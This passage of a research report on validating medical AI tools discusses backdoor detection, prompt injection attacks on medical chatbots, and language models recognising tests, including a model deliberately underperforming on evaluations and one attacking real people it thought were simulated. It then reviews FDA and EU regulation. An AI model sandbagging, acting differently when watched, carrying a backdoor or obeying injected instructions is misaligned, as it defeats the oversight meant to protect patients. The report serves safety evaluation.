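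Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for backdoors without running the model. The method compares a model's weights with those of the original model it was built from, and uses several clean models built from the same original to learn which differences are normal. It identified part of the signal in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models, but none after Khilar corrected for differences in how the models had been trained. The tests used small language models doing an artificial task. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

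In the TrojAI programme, analysis of weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. Reese and colleagues had more success with trigger inversion, which reconstructs the signal from a model's behaviour, but this takes a lot of computing power. They also tested simple classifiers that use a language model's activations to detect whether a backdoor is active. The best classifier for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.935. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods need inputs that set off the backdoor, which a hospital would not normally have.

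High detection rates may also depend on the backdoors that researchers choose to test. Four detectors in the TrojAI programme had perfect AUROCs on one set of language models. When Reese and colleagues tried them on models whose backdoors worked less consistently, results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues likewise note that detectors do well on standard benchmarks but may be unreliable on backdoors in the wild.

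*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. For certain kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone with full access to the weights and training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker can't hide a backdoor this well by poisoning training labels alone. In that case, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can work out what triggers the backdoor. But a hospital is unlikely to have any such examples until something has gone wrong, so this result would probably be more useful for investigating an incident than for preventing one.

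### When the developer hides the results

A developer can also hide a fault without tampering with the tool, by leaving out the hospitals where it did badly or by running several studies and publishing only the best.

Suppose a tool's true sensitivity is exactly 80%, and it passes a study only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 80%. The tool has about a 2.5% chance of passing any one study by luck. If the developer runs ten independent studies, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A reader who sees only the passing study can't tell it apart from an honest success, even if every number in it is correct.

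Unlike a backdoor, this kind of weakness affects ordinary patients, so other people can find it by testing the tool fairly. Three safeguards make it harder to hide.

The first is preregistration, in which researchers publish the plan for a study before they start, including the main measure and the result that would count as success. Outsiders can then see whether the developer changed the measure afterwards or never reported the results. But this works only for studies that the developer registers. A company can still try its tool privately at ten hospitals and then register a study at the one where it performed best. Registration also seems uncommon, since Abulibdeh and colleagues could link few authorised AI devices to registered trials.

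Locked data prevent the developer from choosing the cases or adjusting the tool to suit them. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside contractor held the images and results until the data were final. Similarly, the TrojAI programme evaluated backdoor detectors by having research teams submit their software, which the organisers ran on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues call this crucial for blind testing, and report that detectors easily became too closely fitted to the examples the teams had been given. The same could happen to a diagnostic tool without the developer realising it. But locking the data doesn't oblige anyone to publish a bad result, so the developer and the data holder should agree on publication before the test.

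Independent testing is a stronger check because someone other than the developer chooses the cases, runs the tool and reports the result. It can reveal differences that a buyer would not see in the companies' brochures, as the comparison of seven companies' chest X-ray software did. The tester still needs to be free of financial ties to the developer, and a single test covers only the patients in it.

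If hospitals could have only one of these safeguards, independent testing with guaranteed publication would probably be the most useful, because it depends least on the developer's cooperation. But none of the three would expose a well-designed backdoor. An independent tester who uses ordinary cases will get the same normal answers the developer got.

### How likely is a planted fault?

Researchers planted the faults themselves in all of these experiments, and none of the studies documents a planted fault in a clinical tool that doctors were using on patients. Tamang mentions that real poisoned data from working systems are hard to obtain, which is one reason researchers create their own. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, because hospitals rarely look for backdoors and a successful one would be hard to notice. If a tool misses a tumour, doctors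 will usually assume it made an ordinary mistake.

The threat is worth taking seriously, partly because many companies build on public data and on models that they download from strangers. Reese and colleagues also warn about insiders, who already have legitimate access to the data and the model. Some people could profit from a corrupted tool. Han and colleagues give the example of a drug company that wants a model to favour its product. A business that sells scans could also benefit from a model that recommends too many of them, as the tampered GPT-4o did. A planted fault spreads to every hospital that installs the tool, so an attacker needs to succeed only once. Tamang cites guidance from November 2025 in which a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations lists model poisoning as a threat to AI-enabled medical devices.

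The best counterargument is that attackers often have easier options. In prompt injection, an attacker puts malicious instructions into the text that a language model reads, such as a web page or a clinical note. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated this in 216 conversations between patients and commercial models, and the attack succeeded in 94.4% of trials. Yang and colleagues found that malicious instructions reduced GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88% to 6% without any tampering in training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

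This argument applies mainly to language models. A tool that takes only a scan has no text in which to hide instructions. A backdoor in such a tool would require access first to the training process and later to the patient's image. An outsider would find it hard to get either if the company trained the tool on its own private archive.

A planted fault therefore seems unlikely in a typical imaging tool, and the most plausible source would be a dishonest insider. The concern is greater when a small company downloads a language model from a public repository and adapts it for medicine, because the company may know very little about who trained the model or on what data. In both cases, a hospital is probably much more likely to be harmed by wrong labels, unfamiliar patients or a shortcut than by sabotage.

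Searching for backdoors can still be worthwhile because it sometimes turns up accidental faults. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors when they learn shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. These "natural Trojans" caused many of the programme's false alarms, but an attacker could exploit them like planted ones. A hospital would also want to know about them because a patient's scan could trigger one by accident.

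## Would it reveal a tool that behaves differently when tested?

A backdoor makes a tool go wrong when a rare signal appears. A manufacturer can do the reverse by building a product that works properly only when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars like this in the US for years, and all of them had official approval.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that every car sold in the US meets emission standards, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Volkswagen's cars met the standards in the laboratory. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 had software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre models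 emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, and the 3.0-litre models up to nine times.

The laboratory's readings were accurate, because the cars really were clean during the test. The mistake was inferring that they would be equally clean on the road. Testing ten times as many cars or using better instruments would have given the same misleading result.

Measurements of cars in use exposed the gap between test results and emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits a 2014 study by a West Virginia University team and the International Council on Clean Transportation with raising doubts about how clean the diesels were in everyday driving. Regulators then found the software. EPA accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening for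 defeat devices, the legal term for such software. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

A fault like this is easier to find in the field than a backdoor, because it affects nearly all ordinary use. But confirming a diagnosis can take years, whereas a tester can measure exhaust gas on the spot. A diagnostic tool that did worse in use than in its test could therefore go unnoticed for longer than the cars did.

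### What a diagnostic tool would need

To do what the cars did, a tool would need a cue that distinguishes tests from real use, and something that makes it respond to that cue. Such cues are probably common, since test cases often come in a standard format and half the patients in a test may be ill. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier work in which test-specific terms and unusually formal exchanges helped language models tell tests from real use.

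A developer could make any kind of tool behave differently when tested, even a simple image classifier, as Volkswagen did with its cars. For example, a company that runs its tool on its own servers could give evaluators a large, expensive model and hospitals a cheaper one. That would be fraud, and most developers have little reason to make their product less accurate in use, but a test score alone wouldn't reveal it.

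Otherwise, the model itself would have to infer that it was being tested and act on that. A narrow classifier that takes in a chest X-ray and returns a probability has no plausible way to do this. It may score differently on test images because they look different, but that is an ordinary shortcut or a problem with unfamiliar patients. A general language model could plausibly infer that it is being tested, because its training text includes material about tests and it can reason about its own situation.

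### How often models recognise a test

The highest recent figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a general model made by Anthropic, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, for instance by giving it an opportunity to do something harmful. The model was not necessarily sure that it was being tested, and the figure doesn't measure how it behaves with a patient's scan or symptoms.

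Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. It still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based partly on monitoring during training, outside testing and studies of the model's internal workings.

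Counting only the times a model writes that it is being tested can miss some of its awareness. Anthropic said an earlier model, Mythos 5, had significant awareness of being evaluated that was "not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, the company also used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

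The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and count different things, so they don't conflict. But neither figure shows how much a test score overstates performance in use. Let *t* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, *u* the share of real cases in which it does, and *d* the amount by which the suspicion raises its accuracy. If *d* is the same in both settings:

Overstatement = (*t* − *u*) × *d*

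Suppose a model classifies 96% of test cases and 10% of real cases as tests, and is two percentage points more accurate when it does. Its test score is then about 1.7 points higher than its accuracy in real use. The score isn't inflated if the model classifies real cases as tests just as often, or if the classification doesn't affect its answers.

A model can also misjudge how far a test extends. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too.

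Smaller models are much worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to sort conversations into tests and real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. When the researchers separated the purpose of a prompt from its format, the best model reached only 0.62, and two that had seemed fairly capable fell to about chance because they had mostly been recognising the style of benchmark questions.

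### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. They complied with 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and with 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The models were at least as cautious when told that the stakes were real, so these results don't show that they behave well only for graders. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less resistant to changes in how a request was framed. This correlation was strong (−0.79), but it was the only statistically significant one of 15 between the study's measures.

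A model can change its performance sharply when it has a reason to. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, answered ordinary data-analysis questions. When each question came with a note that high scores would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research, the model deliberately underperformed on 43% of the questions. After further training that taught it that the evaluation had real consequences, it did so on 96%. Without the note, it never underperformed, before or after the training.

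This shows that a language model can hide its ability during a test, but a medical tool that did so would look worse than it is and might never reach patients. The danger to patients comes from a tool that does better in the test than in use. The experiment gives no evidence of that behavior, and the result without the note suggests that a model needs some incentive before it changes its answers.

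For Mythos 5.2, the effect of awareness on behaviour is less clear. In a transcript from the 43%, the model might have become more careful, or it might only have mentioned that the scenario looked artificial and declined to continue. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that the results seemed unreliable.

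### Does it change a diagnosis?

No published study appears to have measured whether a model gives a different diagnosis because it detects that it is being tested. The closest medical studies vary the format of a question or the apparent identity of the person asking.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That study's exam-style prompts required a letter from A to D and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases, four of which were clear emergencies, to six other models in several formats.

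| Format | All cases: answer in the accepted range | Emergencies: urgency underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in prose | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer as one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

All the answers in that 50% advised the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many of the prose answers also told patients to seek more urgent care if they had certain signs, which a single letter can't express. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

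These results show that a test's format can greatly raise or lower a model's score. They don't show that the models recognised a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice was scored.

*IatroBench* (2026) reports that models gave fuller answers to doctors than to patients. For instance, a model would give a doctor a schedule for gradually reducing a drug but refuse to give it to a patient. When advice conflicted with their safety rules, the models included the recommended actions 13.1 percentage points less often if a layperson asked. A developer who writes test questions in a doctor's voice could therefore overstate how much the tool helps patients, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

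*The generative AI Hawthorne effect*, a 2025 study in medical education, comes closer to studying test awareness. When researchers revealed that a questionnaire was for evaluation, models gave more socially desirable answers, with fewer reported symptoms of anxiety and depression. But the models were answering questionnaires, not diagnosing patients.

### How serious is the risk today?

The concern is strongest for general language models that patients or doctors use for medical advice. These models seem to be getting better at recognising tests, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Anthropic expects the problem to grow. Tests of dangerous behaviour may also be easier to recognise than tests of accuracy, because a request for help with a lethal overdose looks much more like a safety test than a question about a sore throat. A medical chatbot could therefore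 be unusually careful in the tests meant to check its safety.

The risk seems remote, though, for most diagnostic products that regulators have cleared, because they are mainly image readers that cannot infer they are being tested. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites an analysis of 1,016 FDA-authorised AI devices that found none used a large language model as of 2024. That figure is old for such a fast-moving field, but the analysis covers many of the tools now in hospitals. Even a language model has no obvious incentive to diagnose pneumonia less accurately in a clinic than in a test.

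When a tool does worse in use than in its test, a hospital should therefore first suspect unfamiliar patients, a shortcut or a change in format. For an image reader, test awareness is hardly worth considering unless the developer has cheated. For a language model, test awareness is an open question, which researchers could answer with fairly modest resources.

### How to make the test informative

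One approach is to make test cases indistinguishable from real ones. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried this with records of AISI staff using a coding assistant. They summarised the real tasks and recreated them in a simulation, where another model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. They showed models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than guessing.

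The models could still distinguish tests of sabotage from real use, because the tasks themselves were unusual. This problem is easier to avoid with diagnostic tools, because reading an ordinary scan is the same task in a test as in a clinic. A tester can use real cases and send them through the same software that the hospital uses. Souly and colleagues also point out that if tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks, the tasks should arouse suspicion about equally often in both, so the test remains a reasonable guide.

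Asking a model to identify test prompts isn't a complete check, because its answer may not reflect all the information it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that, for each of the six models studied, simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. But the classifiers may only be detecting differences in format, and a difference in internal activity doesn't necessarily affect the model's answers.

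The more direct approach is to compare the tool's answers in the test and in the field on matched cases. If the tool reads images, a hospital can run the same files through the tested version and its own installed copy. The two should normally give identical results, so a difference would reveal a changed version, setting or processing step, even if nobody knows the true diagnoses.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester first has to measure how often diagnoses change between two runs in the same setting. If 5% change between those runs, and 5% change between the test and the field, there is no sign that the tool behaves differently when tested.

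With recorded diagnoses, the tester can also see which setting produces better answers. Suppose a model is right on 850 of 1,000 cases in the test and on 825 of the same cases in the field. It was right only in the test on 40 cases and only in the field on 15. If the setting made no difference, those 55 cases should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 1,000. If the test and the field used separate groups of 1,000 patients, the same drop from 85% to 82.5% could easily be due to chance.

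The field cases could come from ordinary use or from a trial run in which doctors don't see the tool's answers. Conversations are harder to match than scans, because a patient's second message depends on the tool's first reply. A tester can replay the opening message, but after that the conversations may diverge for reasons unrelated to the test.

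## What do regulators accept as proof, and how have cleared tools fared?

Regulators must decide whether a company may sell a diagnostic tool long before anyone has seen enough cases to rule out rare failures. In the US, they usually base this decision on a comparison between the new tool and a product already on sale.

### Substantial equivalence

Most AI tools reach US hospitals through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. The company doesn't have to show that patients do better with the device.

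Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on people. A company can often determine whether two products perform alike from laboratory tests or archived scans, which cost much less than enrolling patients.

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how little clinical evidence clearance can involve. It isn't a diagnostic tool, but it went through the same process. According to its clearance file (FDA, 2025), a doctor sets a treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar readings by typing, voice or chat, and the software calculates the next dose. The predicate is d-Nav, an older insulin app.

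The file compares the two apps feature by feature, including who uses them, which insulins they cover and how much they can change a dose at once. UpDoc added voice and chat features, and a lock that sends patients to seek medical help if they report symptoms outside the doctor's plan. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its ease of use. The section on clinical testing reads, in full, "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA cleared the app 85 days after receiving the application.

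The agency generally expects more evidence for software that interprets scans. According to the American College of Radiology (2026), existing rules require some of these products to improve radiologists' performance. But a company can show this with a reader study on archived scans, so it still doesn't have to enrol patients.

A tool with no suitable predicate has to take another route, such as the De Novo process, in which the FDA judges a new kind of device on evidence about that device. IDx-DR took this route using evidence from its prospective trial, and later products could use IDx-DR as a predicate.

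Comparison with a predicate makes sense when a product changes only slightly. A company that adds support for a new scanner shouldn't have to repeat a long trial. But a new tool can miss the same cases as its predicate. If a company tests each tool on scans that include hardly any small tumours, the two could look equivalent even if both miss most small tumours.

### Updating a cleared tool

A validation result applies to the version the company tested. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company normally needs a new 510(k). This requirement discourages improvements as well as harmful changes.

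A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The company describes which changes it may make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then release any change that fits the plan without another submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

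UpDoc's plan allows five kinds of change:

1. New default settings and clinical definitions that don't alter the decision logic.
2. More types of insulin.
3. More dosing options within the logic that the FDA cleared.
4. Changes to the interface that don't affect safety-critical steps.
5. New ways to enter the same data.

Each change has to meet the plan's acceptance criteria before release, and the company has to summarise it in the product's labelling. If the company makes a major change outside the plan without a new submission, the device becomes illegal to sell.

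A plan might let a company retrain its diagnostic tool on new scans as long as sensitivity stays above a set limit. Fixing the limit in advance prevents the company from choosing a convenient one later. But reusing the same test cases for every update could inflate the results, and retraining could introduce a rare failure that the test misses. Such a plan therefore controls known risks better than unknown ones.

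The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), wants these plans to be mandatory. It notes that many cleared models have to stay fixed, which can itself increase risk as patients and scanning methods change. It also wants companies to publish version histories and keep old versions available, so a hospital can find out why its results changed after an update.

### Harrison.ai's petition

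In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries, asked the FDA to let experienced companies skip the 510(k) for some new radiology products. According to its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the affected categories made up about 15% of clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices. They included software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, software that assesses how suspicious those areas are, and triage software that moves urgent scans up the queue.

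To skip review, a company would have needed at least one earlier clearance for a related product. It would also have had to monitor the new product's performance, let users export its results, and sell it only to sites that trained their staff. The FDA could still have inspected the company and managed recalls.

*Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's case for the change, cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. It also says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the US, far less than in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and attributes the difference to regulation. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petition argued that the FDA already had largely the same requirements for the different kinds of detection and diagnosis software, and had granted a partial exemption in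 2018.

Each month of review leaves some patients worse off if a new tool finds cancers that radiologists would miss, as the AI in the MASAI trial appears to have done. But a lack of cleared products is unlikely to be the main reason US radiologists use AI so little. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Cost, or doubts about whether the tools help, may hold hospitals back more.

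Most of the roughly 45 public comments opposed the petition. RSNA argued that failures in radiology AI can go unnoticed, since a missed finding doesn't look like a broken machine. It also said that success with one product doesn't predict success with another, because mammograms and brain scans look entirely different and come from different patients. It added that many radiology practices already find that tools perform worse than expected on their own patients.

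The American College of Radiology was more open to the idea and mostly suggested conditions. Its members worried that hospitals would have to do the checking that the FDA no longer did, without payment. Large hospitals might manage, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The College also noted that the FDA's clearance summaries are the main public source of information about these products, and that exempt products wouldn't have these summaries. It wanted companies to publish a replacement and take part in an independent national registry that compares performance across hospitals.

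The College suggested that if only qualified radiologists use the software, the FDA could accept a standalone accuracy test instead of evidence that the software improves their readings. This suggestion seems mistaken, because even experts don't always respond well to a tool's output, and a standalone test can't detect that.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA turned down the petition on 1 April 2026. In a 16-page response described by Carey, the agency rejected the idea that an earlier clearance shows a company can be trusted with the next product. Developing a tool for a new disease may require different clinical expertise, data and reference standards. Even for the same disease, the test for software that finds a suspicious area differs from the test for software that scores an area a doctor has already picked out.

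The agency also cited its review of every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for this kind of software. It had initially put each one on hold, partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a similar authorised product, so they would have been eligible to skip review under the petition.

This is good evidence that experience doesn't guarantee an adequate study, but weaker evidence that the products would have harmed patients without review. A hold can mean that a tool performed badly or that the company described a sound test poorly. The FDA eventually cleared all of these products. It would help to know how many companies first had to change the tool or its stated use, and how many only had to repeat an analysis or explain it better.

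The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice any change that made a product less safe, because they see the images themselves. The FDA disagreed. In breast screening, a radiologist often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software's flag is a true or false positive. A patient's true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a mistake.

A radiologist can notice a tool's wrong answers without noticing that the tool has become worse. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, a radiologist who sees 20 cancers a year would see it miss an average of four a year instead of two.

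The tool would then miss about four of them instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital would need to pool results from many radiologists to see the change.

The FDA also objected that companies would have written their own monitoring plans and the agency would have had no mechanism to evaluate them. It suggested that Harrison.ai use change control plans to achieve some of its aims. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency also cited the limitations of monitoring products after they go on sale.

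### The discussion paper on generative AI

Four months later, the FDA asked whether monitoring could take on a larger role for generative AI, which produces open-ended output such as text. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from 18 August 2026, is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency says the paper doesn't propose any policy change or tell companies what evidence to submit, and that it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on 19 October. Covington expects that formal policy could still be months or years away.

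The FDA's discussion paper starts with risk, which depends on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), its examples include advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy, which is low risk, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, which is high risk even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the chest pain advice less directive.

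Companies would then test the device in two stages. The FDA says this approach was loosely inspired by how doctors train and qualify. The first stage is benchmarking, or running the finished product through many test cases without patients. Innolitics lists ten things a benchmark could cover, including whether the software recognises emergencies, flags uncertainty, asks the right follow-up questions and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

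The paper lists several problems with public benchmarks, including contamination, saturation and unrepresentative cases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test data. This would help with contamination if developers couldn't see the cases. None of the ten items on Innolitics' list covers models that detect when they are being tested or contain backdoors, although one covers malicious instructions in the input.

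The second stage, clinical confirmation, is meant to show whether the benchmark results hold up in practice. From least to most demanding, the options are:

1. Running the device on past patients' data.
2. Shadow deployment, which means running it on live patients while hiding its outputs from those who treat them.
3. Having actors play patients.
4. Having clinicians judge its output on real cases.
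5. Running a prospective study.

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. This flexibility matters most for tools that patients use directly. A company that only tested its model on past patients' data could miss the problem found in the Oxford experiment, where people using language models did worse than the models alone.

### More uncertainty in return for monitoring

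The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the company monitors it closely after release. The company might rerun the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, has argued for this trade since 2024. It says that a study before release covers only one version of the product on one group of patients, while monitoring covers the product as hospitals use it and can catch problems nobody thought to test for. It adds that the trade would let companies earn revenue sooner, while the safety checks continued for years.

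Only a product in wide use is likely to reach enough ill people to rule out a very rare failure, but patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. If clinicians review a random 1% of outputs and recognise every serious error they see, they will find about one in every 100 serious errors that occur. They also won't catch a disease the tool missed if they can't see it either.

The trade seems reasonable for low-risk advice, or where a doctor checks every output, provided that someone reliably finds out whether the outputs were correct. It is much harder to justify for software that tells people with chest pain to stay at home. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will accept it in practice. Under earlier guidance, data collected after release could already fill gaps in the evidence for some devices, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant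 to agree to this.

A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets companies collect real-world data on digital health products while exempt from the usual authorisation requirements, according to MedTech Dive. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Has the FDA cleared a generative device?

UpDoc says it has the first FDA-cleared software with language models that talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But after the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

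The disagreement is probably about what counts as a generative device. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a language model handles UpDoc's conversations, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin doses. The FDA's public summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. The FDA may therefore regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a new way to enter data, whereas the company describes it by the language model that patients talk to.

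On either view, the FDA had not authorised a generative tool that makes diagnoses. According to its summary, UpDoc doesn't interpret or diagnose symptoms. Several generative tools that read scans have a breakthrough designation, including one that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

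Many people already get medical advice from general chatbots, which don't currently fall under the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic language model to hospitals may face more scrutiny than one whose general chatbot gives similar advice to millions of people.

### What Europe requires

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a company to justify the amount of clinical evidence behind its product, based on the product's purpose and how it works. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, which is an independent organisation appointed by a national authority, checks the evidence before the company can use the CE mark. The Regulation doesn't normally require a new clinical trial for diagnostic software outside the highest risk class, which helps explain why so few studies of European lung-screening products were prospective.

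Products can therefore reach Europe before the US. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced European certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans and helps draft reports. The FDA has not cleared it. The company says it tested each finding against criteria set in advance, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures. With 182 tests, the software could pass a few by luck, so a hospital should ask for the results on each finding.

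The EU's AI Act will add further duties, including human oversight, for high-risk AI. This category includes AI medical devices that need a notified body's approval, as most diagnostic software does. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

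### A mammogram that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, Vara, the Berlin company whose software German radiologists used in the PRAIM study, announced that its software had been certified in Europe to report some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist, which it describes as a world first. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately.

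Vara credits PRAIM for an earlier certification, which let the software act as an independent second reader. For the new certification, it emphasises a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. Vara says it has tracked every case since 2019.

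PRAIM is relevant evidence, but it didn't test using the software without a radiologist, because radiologists could still look at the mammograms that the software labelled normal. Without a radiologist, who is the quickest way to discover a cancer the software missed, a woman might not learn she has cancer until she has symptoms or attends her next screening.

Monitoring the detection rate probably would not reveal the problem at a single site. Suppose radiologists would find 600 cancers among 100,000 women, but the software mistakenly clears 15 of the women with cancer. The total falls to 585, well within the normal variation of about 24 either way. Across a country, among 3 million women, the same proportion would be 450 missed cancers out of 18,000. That is more than three times the normal variation, so monitoring could detect it.

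The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class. Vara's product is in the class below, so outsiders can't rely on such a summary to judge the evidence behind the certification. The most useful results for the company to publish would be those on cancers diagnosed after the software had classified a mammogram as normal.

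### How often companies recall AI devices

In a recall, a company corrects a faulty product or removes it from use. For software, this often means an update. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked 950 FDA-cleared, AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. They grouped these events by the cause the manufacturer gave.

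| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delayed or lost function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference may reflect how new the AI devices are. For a device the FDA cleared in early 2024, the study could only include recalls from its first year.

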